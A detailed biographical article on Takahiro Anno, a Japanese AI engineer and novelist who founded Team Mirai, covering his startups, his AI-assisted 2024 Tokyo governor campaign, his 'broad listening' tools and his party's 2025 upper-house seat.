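# Takahiro Anno: from AI engineer and novelist to leader of Japan's Team Mirai

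## Engineer, company founder and science fiction writer, 1990 to early 2024

Takahiro Anno (born 1 December 1990) is a Japanese software engineer, company founder and science fiction writer who leads the political party Team Mirai ("Team Future"). He first ran for office in 2024, as an independent candidate for governor of Tokyo, and founded the party on 8 May 2025. He has sat in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament, since that summer. He calls his political programme digital democracy, and it consists of using software to gather citizens' views, revise policy in the open and publish how decisions are made.

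Japan's parliament, the Diet, has a lower house, the House of Representatives, and an upper house, the House of Councillors. The lower house has 465 members and the final say in choosing the prime minister. The upper house has 248 members, who serve six-year terms, with half the seats up for election every three years. Voters fill some seats in each house through local constituencies and the rest through proportional representation, which gives parties seats according to their share of the vote. The proportional vote for the upper house is nationwide and fills 50 seats at each election, while the one for the lower house is held separately in 11 regions. In both, officials divide each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and allocate the seats in order of the highest results. For example, if three parties win 100,000, 60,000 and 28,000 votes in a contest for six seats, the six highest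 results are 100,000, 60,000, 50,000, 33,333, 30,000 and 28,000. The parties therefore win three seats, two and one. Proportional representation gives the smallest party a seat even though it would probably have lost every local race. Anno won his own seat in the nationwide proportional vote.

### University and the Matsuo laboratory

Anno attended Kaisei Academy, a private boys' school in Tokyo, then studied engineering at the University of Tokyo. He was in the Department of Systems Innovation, according to *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로*, an interview for HuffPost Korea (조, 2026). Students there learn to model and design large systems, including social and economic ones, rather than one class of machine. Anno concentrated on artificial intelligence, joined Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory and graduated in 2014.

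Matsuo is one of the best-connected AI researchers in Japan. He took his doctorate in engineering at the same university in 2002, worked at a national research institute and at Stanford, and returned to Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007. His biography from JICA, the Japanese government's aid agency, lists his fields as artificial intelligence, web mining (extracting patterns from web pages and the links between them) and deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples). Anno was a student when deep learning moved from the margins of the field to its centre, after a deep network beat every rival by a wide margin in a well-known image recognition contest in 2012.

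Besides doing research, Matsuo Lab runs joint projects with companies, teaches courses in deep learning and data science, and helps people start businesses. It now has an incubation team whose staff mentor founders, design entrepreneurship courses and run communities for people who have started companies or want to. Much of this support may well be newer than Anno's time there, but it was already possible to go from the laboratory into business. Katsuya Uenoyama had worked for a large foreign consulting firm, taken a doctorate in machine learning under Matsuo and, in 2012, founded the company that became PKSHA Technology, according to the corporate profile in PKSHA Workplace's *生成AIを利用した社内ナレッジの蓄積・管理と業務への活用*. Matsuo became PKSHA's technical adviser in July 2014. Two years later, PKSHA gave Anno his first company to run.

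### Consulting, and a comedy act with a robot

Before that, Anno worked at Boston Consulting Group, an American management consultancy he joined in 2015. That year he was also the engineer on the comedy team Peppers, a duo of one human and one robot. The robot was Pepper, a talking humanoid about 1.2 metres tall that the telecoms group SoftBank had just put on general sale.

Peppers entered the M-1 Grand Prix, Japan's best-known contest for *manzai*, a form of stand-up for two in which one performer says absurd things and the other quickly corrects them. The act got through the first round in 2015 and 2016. This was a modest result for a comedy act, since thousands enter and several more rounds follow before the televised final, but it is more interesting as engineering because *manzai* depends on timing. A robot that answers half a second late ruins the joke, so a good part of the engineer's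 work was presumably getting the timing right.

### BEDORE: automated conversation

Anno's next job was also in automated dialogue. In October 2016 PKSHA set up a subsidiary, BEDORE, to specialise in it, and made him its head. The product was a "dialogue engine", the software behind a chatbot that answers enquiries for a business. It appealed to buyers partly because of Japan's labour shortage, since a company that could not find enough people to answer questions could leave the routine ones to software.

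Commercial dialogue engines of that generation broadly worked by matching a customer's question to a stored one and returning a prepared answer, rather than composing a reply word by word as ChatGPT does. The client first supplied a list of questions that customers ask and an approved answer to each. When a customer typed a message, the software split it into words (a separate step in Japanese, which puts no spaces between them) and estimated which stored question it most resembled. If one match was clearly the best, the customer received the prepared answer. If several were close, the software could ask a follow-up question to choose between them, and if none was close it could pass the customer to a human. Matching was difficult because people ask how to reset a password in many different ways, and few use the manual's wording. Restricting the software to approved answers also had a safety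 advantage, because it could not invent an answer, though it could still choose the wrong one.

Anno would be more exactly described as the founding head of BEDORE, a PKSHA Technology subsidiary, than as its founder. Team Mirai told voters in its official leaflet for the 2025 election that he had founded two AI startups, and BEDORE has to be one of them. He did lead the business from its first year, but PKSHA created the company and, it seems, the technology it used. PKSHA's corporate history dates a first software module for understanding text in dialogue to December 2014 and a second, for understanding dialogue, to October 2015, a year before BEDORE existed. BEDORE also lacked the independence people usually expect of a startup. PKSHA's *連結子会社の商号変更に関するお知らせ* (2022), a notice to investors about name changes at two subsidiaries, lists PKSHA as the owner of all of BEDORE's shares.

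According to the same notice, Uenoyama, the founder of the parent company, was BEDORE's representative director by February 2022. Anno's tenure had therefore ended by then, and he had long since started something else. The subsidiary was due to become PKSHA Workplace that April.

### MNTSQ: software that reads contracts

In November 2018, Anno co-founded MNTSQ, a startup that makes software for contract work. The company is named after Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French theorist of law and government. MNTSQ is the consonants of his name, and Japanese speakers pronounce it "Montesquieu".

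The legal half of the idea for MNTSQ, Anno's second startup, came from Ryuhei Itaya, a lawyer who had been an associate at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, one of Japan's four major law firms. In *Digitalization of contract operations*, an article from MUFG Innovation Partners, one of MNTSQ's investors, Itaya says he was bothered that when a lawyer does excellent work and wins favourable terms for a client, someone inexperienced on the other side has often accepted an unfair agreement without noticing. He came to think that AI could narrow this gap in knowledge. The article credits Itaya with launching the company, so Anno's claim to be a founder is sound, but he shares it with Itaya.

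The "CLM" in the main product's name, MNTSQ CLM, stands for "contract lifecycle management", which covers drafting, reviewing and signing a contract, then storing it where people can find it when a renewal date or a dispute comes up. MUFG Innovation Partners describes MNTSQ's method as a combination of the law firm's know-how with a machine learning system specialised in contracts and legal affairs. Software of this type splits a contract into clauses and sorts them by what they do, such as limiting liability or allowing one side to terminate. Engineers can train a program to do that with enough examples, but comparing a liability clause with others is only useful if the program also draws on lawyers' knowledge of which versions are normal and which ought to worry the person about to sign.

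Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu contributed money as well as expertise, and large companies became customers, including the industrial group Hitachi and the trading house Mitsubishi Corporation, which MNTSQ began to supply in 2021. On 4 June 2024, Nishimura & Asahi (2024), a rival law firm with more than 800 professionals in over 20 offices, announced a strategic collaboration with MNTSQ that included an investment. Competing law firms do not often pay for the same tool, so the support of two of the largest is decent evidence that MNTSQ's software was worth having. It is weaker evidence that the company was doing what Itaya set out to do. Mitsubishi and Hitachi have their own legal departments and are seldom the uninformed party in a negotiation. Helping such companies handle contracts faster and more carefully could leave a small supplier no better off, or slightly worse off, unless the standard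 terms the product encourages are also fairer.

Two days after that announcement, Anno declared his candidacy for governor of Tokyo. He brought to the campaign a habit he had formed at both companies of using software to sort text into categories. BEDORE's software matched sentences that customers had written in their own words to questions the business could answer, and MNTSQ's sorts the clauses of long documents into types that a lawyer can check. Broad listening, the technique Anno later promoted in politics, does something similar with public opinion. It involves collecting a very large number of comments and using AI to group and summarise them so that decision-makers can take them in.

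### Fiction

Anno also wrote science fiction during these years. His first published story, "Continuous Integration", won an Excellence Award, a prize below the grand prize, at the sixth Nikkei Hoshi Shinichi Award in 2019. The newspaper company Nikkei sponsors the award, named after Shinichi Hoshi, a master of the very short story who wrote more than 1,000 works. Its judges look for fiction based on scientific thinking and original ideas, according to Dentsu-ho's *The 5th Nikkei "Hoshi Shinichi Award"* (2018), and the year before Anno's prize they gave the top award in the general division to a story about AI. The physicist Hirosi Ooguri praised "Continuous Integration", and an editor at Hayakawa Publishing, Japan's leading science fiction house, asked Anno for a novel.

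The story's title is a term from software engineering. In continuous integration, programmers merge their changes into a shared body of code many times a day instead of saving them for one large release, and automatic tests check whether each change has broken anything. The practice rests on the assumption that a large and important text is safer when people revise it constantly, in small steps and in view of one another. Anno later applied the same assumption to public policy.

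The novel, *Circuit Switcher*, won an Excellence Award at the ninth Hayakawa SF Contest in 2021, where the critic and novelist Hiroki Azuma was among the judges. Hayakawa published it on 19 January 2022. It is a thriller set in a near-future Japan where cars are driverless. An attacker takes the head of a driving-software company captive in one of these cars, accuses the prisoner of murder and broadcasts the interrogation online.

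The charge has some logic to it. A human driver in an emergency swerves or brakes on reflex, and few people would call the outcome a choice. A self-driving car follows its software, and engineers decided how that software would respond with time to think, possibly years earlier. If the software steers the car away from one person and into another, somebody may in effect have decided in advance which kind of person it would hit. The novel is about whether that decision-maker is responsible for the death as a driver would be, as a killer would be, or not at all. The question suits a thriller because the usual replies (that the cars save lives on average, that no individual wrote the whole program) are reasonable but would not comfort the victim's family. The game designer Hideo Kojima recommended the book and gave it five stars out of five. In May 2022 Anno joined the Science Fiction and Fantasy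 Writers of Japan, the country's professional association in the genre.

This plot contrasts with the way Anno talks about AI as a politician. In an interview for The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a New York Times report, he said Western audiences may think of the killer cyborg in *The Terminator*, while Japanese audiences are more likely to think of Doraemon, the friendly robot cat of the manga series. "Japanese people do not fear AI," he said. That is a broad generalisation, and *Circuit Switcher* does not fit it well. The novel resembles neither *The Terminator* nor *Doraemon*. The fear in it is of what people have built into a machine, and of what other people will do about it, rather than of a machine that turns on people.

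Anno then published shorter pieces. "Freefall" appeared in an anthology of stories about the year 2084, and "Secret Prompt", named after the written instructions that people give to a generative AI model, appeared in the anthology *AI and SF*. Shueisha published "Deep Facers" in June 2023. "Pure Human Art" came out in the February 2023 issue of *S-F Magazine*, about half a year after image generators such as Stable Diffusion had made it possible for anyone to produce a competent picture by typing a sentence. Nobody had needed the label in its title while all art was human, but once machines could paint, the label might be worth money and somebody would have to work out how to check it.

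### Art school, a government panel and the prime minister's voice

By then Anno was making art with AI himself. In 2022 he completed a course at the Royal College of Art in London with work on AI in art. Accounts of the qualification disagree. Some call it a bachelor's degree, but the college is a postgraduate school and awards none. It does offer a graduate diploma, which prepares students for a master's course and ranks at bachelor's level in the British system, and this may explain the confusion. In 2023 his AI art won awards in Japan at the Asia Digital Art Award in Fukuoka and the AI Art Grand Prix.

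Anno also advised the government as a member of a working group on digital legislation at the Digital Agency, which Japan created in 2021 to modernise the government's computer systems and procedures. The group's subject was close to MNTSQ's. Statutes, like contracts, are long documents full of cross-references, so a change to one clause can break another without anyone noticing, and officials in Japan have traditionally tracked such changes by hand. Anno's role was advisory, but it let him see legislation from the drafting side before he first stood for election. The agency has since closed the group.

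Anno's best-known contact with government before he became a politician came on 9 May 2023, when Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, also a former Kaisei pupil, invited AI researchers and engineers to his office. ChatGPT had been released less than six months earlier. Anno exchanged opinions on AI with Kishida and then surprised him with an AI imitation of Kishida's voice. Voice-cloning software uses recordings to learn what distinguishes a speaker's voice, such as pitch, tone and rhythm, and can then make that voice say things the speaker never said. A prime minister's voice is easy to clone because hours of clean recordings are public. The demonstration let Kishida hear for himself what a forger might do with his voice. Two days later the government's new AI strategy council met for the first time, chaired by Anno's old professor, Matsuo.

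## The campaign for governor of Tokyo and its software, June 2024 to April 2025

Anno announced on 6 June 2024 that he would run for governor of Tokyo. He was 33, had never held elected office and had no party backing. The incumbent, Yuriko Koike, was seeking a third term and faced 55 challengers, the largest field in the contest's history according to The Japan Times (2024).

Anno's case for running was as much about how elections work as about Tokyo. He told reporters that candidates had always used campaigns to broadcast their own views, and that technology could help them use campaigns to listen to other people's. Hirokazu Nishio, an engineer on the campaign, recorded these remarks in *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo* ("Yasuno" is a translation program's misreading of "Anno"). Anno promised to release the campaign's software as open source after the vote, so that anyone could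 read, reuse and alter the code. He also wanted residents to vote directly on issues, using Japan's national identity card, My Number, to prevent anyone from voting twice. He had consulted Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and he read out Tang's comment: "Mr. Anno is not protesting. I like that very much."

### Campaigning without a party

Anno ran as an independent, without a party to supply money, local branches and people to put up posters. Tokyo had about 14,000 official poster boards for this election, and sending somebody to every one was a serious burden for each campaign. Team Anno, the volunteers and engineers who ran his campaign, built an online map of the boards to direct the work. By 1 July, a supporter was marvelling that an unknown independent had covered more than 90% of them.

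Many of the volunteers were software engineers, and Nishio thought this mattered more than any single tool. In his *Diary 2024-07-01* (2024) he wrote that the team could build things as the need arose, without ordering them from a contractor. The poster map, a map of early voting sites and a telephone version of the candidate's chatbot were not in the original plan. The staff also made small changes as needed. When someone wrongly complained that the campaign's anonymous opinion form required a Google account, they added "No Google account required" to its title and thanked the critic.

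Election law limited what software could do. Campaign leaflets need an official certificate, and the law restricts their number. Nishio described a way round the limit, in which a political organisation hands out unlimited leaflets that show the candidate's silhouette but no name or photograph. Team Anno considered this method unethical and did not use it.

### Broad listening, step by step

For broad listening, the campaign used Talk to the City, an open-source program from the AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit that the computer scientist Peter Eckersley founded in 2021. Nishio had tried it only a week before the announcement, on comments that 2,013 people had sent to Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs about AI and copyright. The program extracted 5,957 opinions from them. Nishio explained how the program works in *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu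 Nishio* (2024).

The first step is to gather text, and Team Anno collected public posts on X with the hashtag #TOKYOAI. The program accepts any text, including survey answers and comments under news articles. A large language model then rewrites each comment as one or more short statements, so that a post complaining about both nursery places and crowded trains can be filed as two separate points.

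Next, a model converts each statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Statements with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the program measures this with the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists when each is treated as an arrow. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but these examples use two. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is zero, which suggests that the statements have little to do with each other.

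The program groups similar statements into clusters and reduces the whole collection to two dimensions for viewing as a map of coloured dots. To identify a cluster's topic, it scores each word by its frequency in that cluster multiplied by the logarithm of (number of clusters ÷ number of clusters containing the word). "Tokyo" probably appears in every cluster, which would make its score zero, because log 1 is zero. "Nursery" would score highly if it appeared often in one cluster and nowhere else. A language model then writes a commentary on each cluster. The candidate and staff read the map and decide whether anything in it should change their policies.

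Polis, an older tool that Taiwan had used since 2015, asks participants to vote for or against individual sentences and clusters people by their votes. Participants get tired when there are too many sentences, and many of the sentences are repetitive. Talk to the City avoids this by letting people write what they like, where they like. But its embeddings mostly record what a person is talking about, and show less clearly than votes whether the person agrees, so "raise the tax" and "do not raise the tax" can end up close together.

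The size of a cluster is a poor guide to public opinion because people who post under a candidate's hashtag are not a random sample of Tokyo. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) report that Anno acknowledged to them that the users may be self-selecting and that the AI may distort what they wrote. He said he used the tools to discover a range of views rather than to count votes. That is a sensible use, and more modest than the direct voting he had proposed in June. The team's first report, on 12 June, analysed reactions to his candidacy, and Anno said it gave him a more concrete picture of what interested and worried people about him.

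### AI Anno

The campaign also answered questions through "AI Anno", an animated likeness of the candidate on a continuous YouTube livestream. Viewers typed questions, and it replied aloud, drawing on the manifesto. It answered 8,600 questions in 17 days, about 500 a day.

Nishio gave several reasons for this format. A human candidate has to sleep and can only meet voters who are in the same place. Japanese audiences already knew how to talk to a VTuber, a streamer who performs as an animated character, and shy viewers could watch other people's exchanges before trying one. The livestream also left a written record, so the team could feed the comments into Talk to the City, whereas a conversation outside a station usually goes unrecorded.

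Unlike BEDORE's chatbots, AI Anno composed its own replies, so it could answer questions nobody had foreseen. But it could also commit the candidate to a policy he had never proposed. Team members therefore used human feedback to improve the answers during the campaign. They later published a full review of what had gone wrong, one of dozens of articles that Nishio lists in *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*. Nishio says the team wrote the articles to make it easier for future candidates to run.

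### A manifesto anyone could edit

Anno put his manifesto on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it. Readers could open an "issue" to raise a point for discussion, or send a "pull request", a proposed edit that shows the exact words to be removed and added. If the team accepted an edit, it merged the new wording into the manifesto, and the old version stayed on the public record. Anno was applying continuous integration, the software method that had given his first story its title, to a political programme.

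In July 2024 a user called sumersummer800 proposed that Anno's health policy include public funding for a vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus that can be dangerous to babies. The vaccine is given in pregnancy and protects the child after birth. By the next day, the campaign had accepted the change and added the new text to the manifesto. Anno offered this case when Schneier and Sanders asked him for a meaningful example, so it is presumably one of the best rather than a typical one. The campaign accepted 87 changes in all, some of them technical corrections. Anno made the final decisions, which limited the public's power but made him clearly answerable for the result.

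People could also propose fixes to the campaign's software, including the program that automatically reviewed incoming issues. One programmer who read its code joked that nobody who writes Python all over a YAML file should be governor. Python is a programming language and YAML is a format for settings, so a YAML file is an awkward place for so much code. *Diary 2024-06-24* (2024) records that somebody had already submitted a fix.

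Some people objected to a manifesto that changed during the campaign. This was a reasonable objection, because early voting was under way and people who had already voted for Anno might have done so on slightly different promises. Waseda University's manifesto institute, however, gave Anno 50 points, the highest score of any candidate it assessed, and Koike came next with 34. Its reasons included his analysis of current conditions and his participatory approach. The institute counts citizens' involvement among its criteria, so a manifesto built this way was likely to do well. The score is good evidence that Anno had prepared more carefully than his rivals, but it shows little about whether he could have carried out his policies. The Asahi Shimbun, reporting the results, still called the candidates' pledges half-baked.

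Someone at Liquitous, a civic technology company whose platform, Liqlid, lets municipalities consult their residents online, raised a more probing objection. Posting as maronkouhou after the election, this person wrote that Liqlid had almost the same technical basis as Anno's system, including the clustering of opinions and the hiding of defamatory comments. The writer added that Anno's sympathisers could relax because local governments across Japan were already using Liqlid. The posts, which *Linquitous* reproduces, also questioned whether technical efficiency would shorten the democratic process, and whether it should. Much depends on how officials design a consultation and how much they let residents influence the outcome.

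The first part is a fair correction to any claim that Anno invented the technique, though Liquitous had a product to sell. The second part applies to any such tool, because a city can sort 10,000 comments in an afternoon and still ignore them all.

Anno does not seem to have answered Liquitous directly, but he and Nishio conceded much of the second point in a public conversation on 8 September 2024. In *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, Nishio recalled that people who looked at the campaign's map of dots had nowhere to gather and discuss it. Anno agreed that viewing the map was rather like looking at a website. Both wanted the map to start a discussion.

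### The result and its causes

Koike won on 7 July with 2,918,015 votes (42.8%). Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who also ran as an independent, came second with 1,658,363 (Tokyo Metropolitan Election Administration Commission, 2024). The opposition politician Renho came third, the former general Toshio Tamogami fourth, and Anno fifth with 154,638 votes (2.3%). Anno's team described this as the most votes ever for a candidate in their thirties, and the most for anyone with neither a supporting organisation nor experience in elected office.

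Two days later, Anno complained on the TBS programme *news23* that television had not covered him "for a second" before the vote. He said that AI Anno answered questions better than Koike's "AI Yuriko" and would have had news value, according to a post quoted in *Diary 2024-07-10* (2024). He could not see why broadcasters had covered nuisance candidates but not serious ones. He also objected that their criteria for choosing the "major" candidates were unclear, though stations cannot give 56 people equal time. The established media had expected a duel between Koike and Renho, as Sasada notes in *変わるテレビの選挙報道*, a study of television's election coverage. Ishimaru's second place, which owed much to online clips of his speeches, suggests that they had misjudged the race more generally.

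On 16 July Anno published a reflection on the blogging site note, titled "Why Was an Unknown Engineer Able to Gain 150,000 Votes". In the *news23* interview he had stressed using AI alongside traditional campaigning. His own account cannot establish why people voted for him. The software set him apart from the other candidates, but there was no similar campaign without it to compare his with.

Even if a different voter had asked each of AI Anno's 8,600 questions, and all of them had then voted for Anno, they would account for less than 6% of his total. Most of his supporters must have come to him some other way, perhaps by watching the livestream or hearing that such a candidate existed. Hasegawa (2026), in *2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election*, places the election in a trend since the 1990s of growing distrust of parties and growing support for independents, which may also have helped him.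 That trend explains why an independent might do well, but not why Anno finished ahead of some 50 other candidates. Anno later co-wrote *Comparative Analysis of the Main Candidates in the 2024 Tokyo Gubernatorial Election* (Miyazaki, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025), which found large differences in how seven candidates used X but did not test whether those differences won votes.

### Advising the governor's project

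Around September, Anno began talking to Koike, who had beaten him in the election. On 13 November 2024 he became an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, a foundation that the metropolitan government funds to improve its digital services. The foundation is separate from the government, so Anno had not joined Koike's administration, but Koike announced the appointment in her press conference slides of 22 November, giving its purpose as advice on broad listening.

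The first use was a public consultation on what Tokyo should be like in the 2050s. Residents could reply by post, email, online form or X, where one of the hashtags meant "tell Yuriko". One child under ten asked for shoes that float in the air. By 12 December the government had received 11,388 ideas and extended the deadline by a week, according to slides from Koike's next briefing. On 31 January 2025 it announced that it had updated its long-term strategy after analysing 27,915 opinions with Talk to the City and other methods.

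Tokyo's earlier strategies had no heading for tourism, but the analysis found so many comments about it under culture and entertainment that officials created one, as Nishio describes in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*. Clustering is well suited to finding such gaps because it does not start from a government's existing departments. In slides for a national government panel, Anno added that the city had identified support for young people as a neglected issue and had split "safety and security" into disaster prevention and public order. New headings do not necessarily lead to new policies, however. Anno also said that comments had increased a hundredfold and that sorting them, which had taken weeks by hand, now took a day. The software explains the faster sorting, but a well-publicised appeal from the governor probably accounts for much of the increase in comments.

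In February 2025, Anno's role at GovTech Tokyo expanded to cover the use of AI in general. He also sat on the city's AI strategy council with Matsuo, his former professor.

### Digital Democracy 2030 and a book

In January 2025 Anno launched Digital Democracy 2030, a philanthropically funded project to build open-source software that any government or party could use. Its three initial aims were to improve Talk to the City, to build a dashboard showing where political money comes from and where it goes, and to build a platform for large-scale discussion of policy, a tool the governor's campaign had lacked.

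Its design drew on two Taiwanese systems. On Join, a government website, the relevant department must reply in writing within two months to any petition that gains 5,000 supporters within 60 days. In his slides, Anno credited Join with 172 adopted policies by January 2025 but noted that it has no way of deepening a discussion. vTaiwan, which volunteers started outside government, brings officials, experts and affected groups together for deeper discussion, but ordinary people find it harder to take part in. Anno proposed that participants first vote on which issues matter, then discuss the chosen issues, and then work on specific solutions, with AI summarising the discussion along the way.

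Anno thought a new website would soon be deserted, so the discussion should take place on social networks people already used. Giving the results an official role would give people a reason to take part, and identity checks with the My Number card would make it harder for organised groups to flood a debate. After visiting Taiwan, he also concluded that such systems should not rely on one famous person. He said in February that use of Join had shrunk after Tang left government and the site lost engineering support. These decisions partly answered Liquitous's objection, since most of them concern the process rather than the software.

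Bungeishunju published Anno's book *1% Revolution* on 6 February 2025. According to Nishio, a long public conversation about Anno's advisory post had covered a plan to phase in direct democracy, starting at 1%. Digital Democracy 2030 presented itself as politically neutral, which became harder to maintain when its founder started a party three months later.

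## Founding Team Mirai and entering the Diet, May to December 2025

On 8 May 2025 Anno announced that he had founded Team Mirai and would lead it into that summer's election for the House of Councillors. The Japan Times reported that he called this a "baseless, fameless and fundless challenge" with a good chance of winning. The phrase plays on an old saying that a Japanese politician needs a local support base, a well-known name and a bag of money.

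Anno formed a party partly because independents can stand for the upper house in a local constituency, but only parties and similar groups can submit a list for the nationwide proportional vote. His 154,638 votes for governor would have been far too few to win a seat in the Tokyo constituency, where the lowest-placed winner in 2022 received more than 560,000. A group with no Diet members must field at least ten candidates to submit a list. In May, Anno planned to field at least ten newcomers, seven in constituencies and three on the list.

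As an adviser at GovTech Tokyo, he could help officials sort residents' comments, but the officials chose the subject and decided what to do with the results. Schneier and Sanders quote him as saying he wanted to open up discussions that politicians had settled within the Diet. He described Team Mirai as a "utility party" that would supply tools to other institutions, and in his August 2026 interview with HuffPost Korea he said its greatest success would be for other parties and local governments to use its systems. This is an odd ambition for a party, and Digital Democracy 2030 already existed to build such tools. But a party could add a vote in the Diet and, if it did well enough, public money for engineers.

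### What Anno took from Plurality

Much of the thinking behind Team Mirai came from Plurality, a programme by Audrey Tang and the American economist Glen Weyl for technology that helps people cooperate across differences. Tang, Weyl and many volunteers wrote the book *Plurality* publicly on GitHub, much as Anno's supporters had revised his manifesto.

One technique in this tradition looks for proposals that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose voters fall into two groups of equal size. Proposal A has the support of 95% of one group and 25% of the other, while proposal B has 55% in both. A wins a simple vote by 60% to 55%. But multiplying the two groups' shares gives about 0.24 for A and 0.30 for B, so a system that ranks proposals by this product puts B first. Polis can rank statements similarly.

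Anno seems to have adopted the attitude more than the scoring method. Talk to the City groups opinions by topic and doesn't calculate such a score, but Team Mirai's manifesto summary commits the party to treating other politicians as colleagues, avoiding attacks that stir up division, and changing its policies when someone offers a better answer. The Japan Times still called the party "technocratic", even though Tang and Weyl present Plurality as an alternative to technocracy. The label is somewhat justified, because many of the candidates came from the technology industry and Anno kept the final say over which of the public's proposals to accept.

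### The candidates, the platform and the telephone AI

Team Mirai eventually fielded 15 candidates, with an average age of 35. Twelve stood in constituencies, while Anno, Eitaro Suda and Satoshi Takayama stood on the national list. Suda and Takayama had between them worked on self-driving transport, in consulting and at an AI startup. Yukiya Yamane, the candidate in Aichi, was a service designer who had worked for the advertising company Dentsu and on secondment at Toyota. The Chiba candidate was a web engineer, the Saitama candidate had spent 18 years in IT, and the Osaka candidate handled public relations for an IT startup. By contrast, Yusuke Kawabata, the candidate in Ehime, was a former Internal Affairs Ministry official who had also run a city's finance department.

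These leaflets come from the official election bulletin, which local authorities distribute to households, so they reached people who don't use GitHub. The party's two main promises were long-term economic growth and transparent politics. For growth, it proposed investment in AI and self-driving vehicles, tax cuts for families with several children and lower social insurance contributions. It also promised automatic tax returns, online voting and full disclosure of political money. It said it took no corporate donations and held no fundraising parties.

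Team Mirai's national leaflet also gave a telephone number people could call to ask "AI Anno" questions. The constituency leaflets gave the same number but called the service "policy AI", presumably because they were promoting other candidates. Such a service works much like the 2024 livestream, except that it must first turn the caller's speech into text. It suits people who are uncomfortable with websites.

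Readers of the party's online manifesto could question an AI and propose changes while chatting with it. The software, Idobata, turned a conversation into a formal proposal on GitHub, so people no longer had to learn a programmer's tool. The number of proposals rose to about 9,700, of which the party accepted 348, according to Schneier and Sanders. The chatbot submitted 98% of the proposals but only 190 of those accepted. The party therefore accepted about one in 50 of the chatbot's proposals, compared with roughly four in five of the small number that people submitted without it. Some of that small number may have been corrections by the party's own volunteers, which could partly explain the higher rate.

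Another tool, Action Board, awarded supporters points for putting up posters, handing out flyers or reposting the party's messages. By late November 2025 more than 19,000 users had recorded over 240,000 actions, and the Democratic Party for the People, an opposition party, had launched its own version. Although Anno had complained in 2024 that candidates used campaigns only to broadcast their views, Action Board mostly helped him broadcast his own more effectively.

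### The asthma dispute

On 17 June 2025, Anno asked online whether public health insurance should cover some asthma medication. He was referring to people who do nothing to prevent attacks and then take a quick-acting medicine when they have one.

Anno suggested that insurance should not cover reliever inhalers for asthma patients who rely on them alone. A reliever opens the airways within minutes, but many patients also use a preventive inhaler every day to control inflammation. Relying on the reliever alone is risky because the inflammation goes untreated. Anno presented the idea as a way to balance fair savings with patients' health. Working-age patients in Japan normally pay 30% of the cost of a prescription, so without insurance they would pay 1,000 yen instead of 300 for a 1,000-yen reliever.

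Patients and doctors heavily criticised the post and questioned whether Team Mirai knew enough about medicine to make proposals on matters of life and death. A higher price for reliever inhalers might persuade some people to use a preventive inhaler, but it might also leave others without the drug they need to breathe during an attack. People who have neglected prevention may need the reliever more than careful patients do.

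Anno apologised on 25 June and said he had never meant to make patients uneasy. He maintained that an ageing country faces hard choices about health spending and must direct care to those who need it most. That is a reasonable position, but he had picked a bad example. The dispute also showed a drawback of making policy in public. Unlike a bad software proposal, which harms nobody until someone merges it, a party leader's tentative question about a drug can frighten the people who depend on it.

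### The fact-checker

Anno had also developed open-source AI software for fact-checking claims on social media. In June 2025 Komeito, a centrist party then in the governing coalition, adopted part of it. Such software generally picks out a factual claim, compares it with reference material and drafts a verdict.

Fact-checking specialists objected that their field's international standards require non-partisanship. They also warned that a governing party with such a system might suppress speech. Anno replied, "I do not believe that it will directly lead to suppression of speech."

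He was probably right about the direct effect, since calling a post false does not delete it. But his reply does not answer the objection about partisanship. Even if every verdict were correct, a party could check falsehoods about itself and ignore those about its rivals. Open code lets outsiders inspect how the software reaches a verdict, but not why staff chose one post over another. Komeito's departure from the government in October 2025 eased the worry about state power, but not the worry about a party judging political claims.

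### One seat and legal party status

Forecasters initially gave Team Mirai no chance of a seat, though by 17 July one broadcaster thought it might win one. On 20 July the party received 1,517,890 proportional votes, or 2.6%, and its candidates won no constituencies. The proportional votes earned it one seat, which went to Anno. Because seats are allocated by successive division, a second seat depended on half the party's total, 758,945, which was too low.

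Anno's term began on 29 July 2025, the day after the terms of the members elected in 2019 ended. Some sources give 1 August, probably because the new Diet session opened that day.

The result also made Team Mirai legally a political party. A political group qualifies if it has five Diet members, or if it has at least one and won 2% of the national vote in the last lower house election or either of the last two upper house elections. Qualifying parties can accept company donations, which Team Mirai had renounced, and can run the same lower house candidate in a constituency and on a proportional list.

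They can also claim a public subsidy. The state sets aside 250 yen a year per resident, about 31.5 billion yen in total, and distributes half by parties' number of Diet members and half by their votes. Anno estimated Team Mirai's annual share at 100 to 200 million yen, roughly 0.3% to 0.6% of the total. That percentage was well below its 2.6% of the vote because the party had only one lawmaker and the calculation includes earlier elections it had not contested.

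### Engineers and the party's accounts

Anno used part of the subsidy to hire software engineers. In September he announced the Nagatacho Engineer Team, named after the Tokyo district where the Diet stands. Its small staff relied heavily on Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. Anno remained lead engineer on some products.

In October the team released Marumie, a tool that displays the party's income and spending in close to real time. Jun Ito was the lead developer. Marumie takes transactions from the party's bank accounts and credit cards and shows them as a diagram of branching bands, each with a width proportional to the amount it represents. Under the ordinary rules, parties report once a year and the authorities publish the reports the following autumn, so the public may wait nearly two years to see a payment made in January.

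Marumie makes it harder to hide a payment among hundreds of pages of financial records. But it can only show money that passes through the linked accounts, so it would miss cash held elsewhere and income that never reaches the party's bank. Several of Japan's political funding scandals have involved money that politicians left out of their records.

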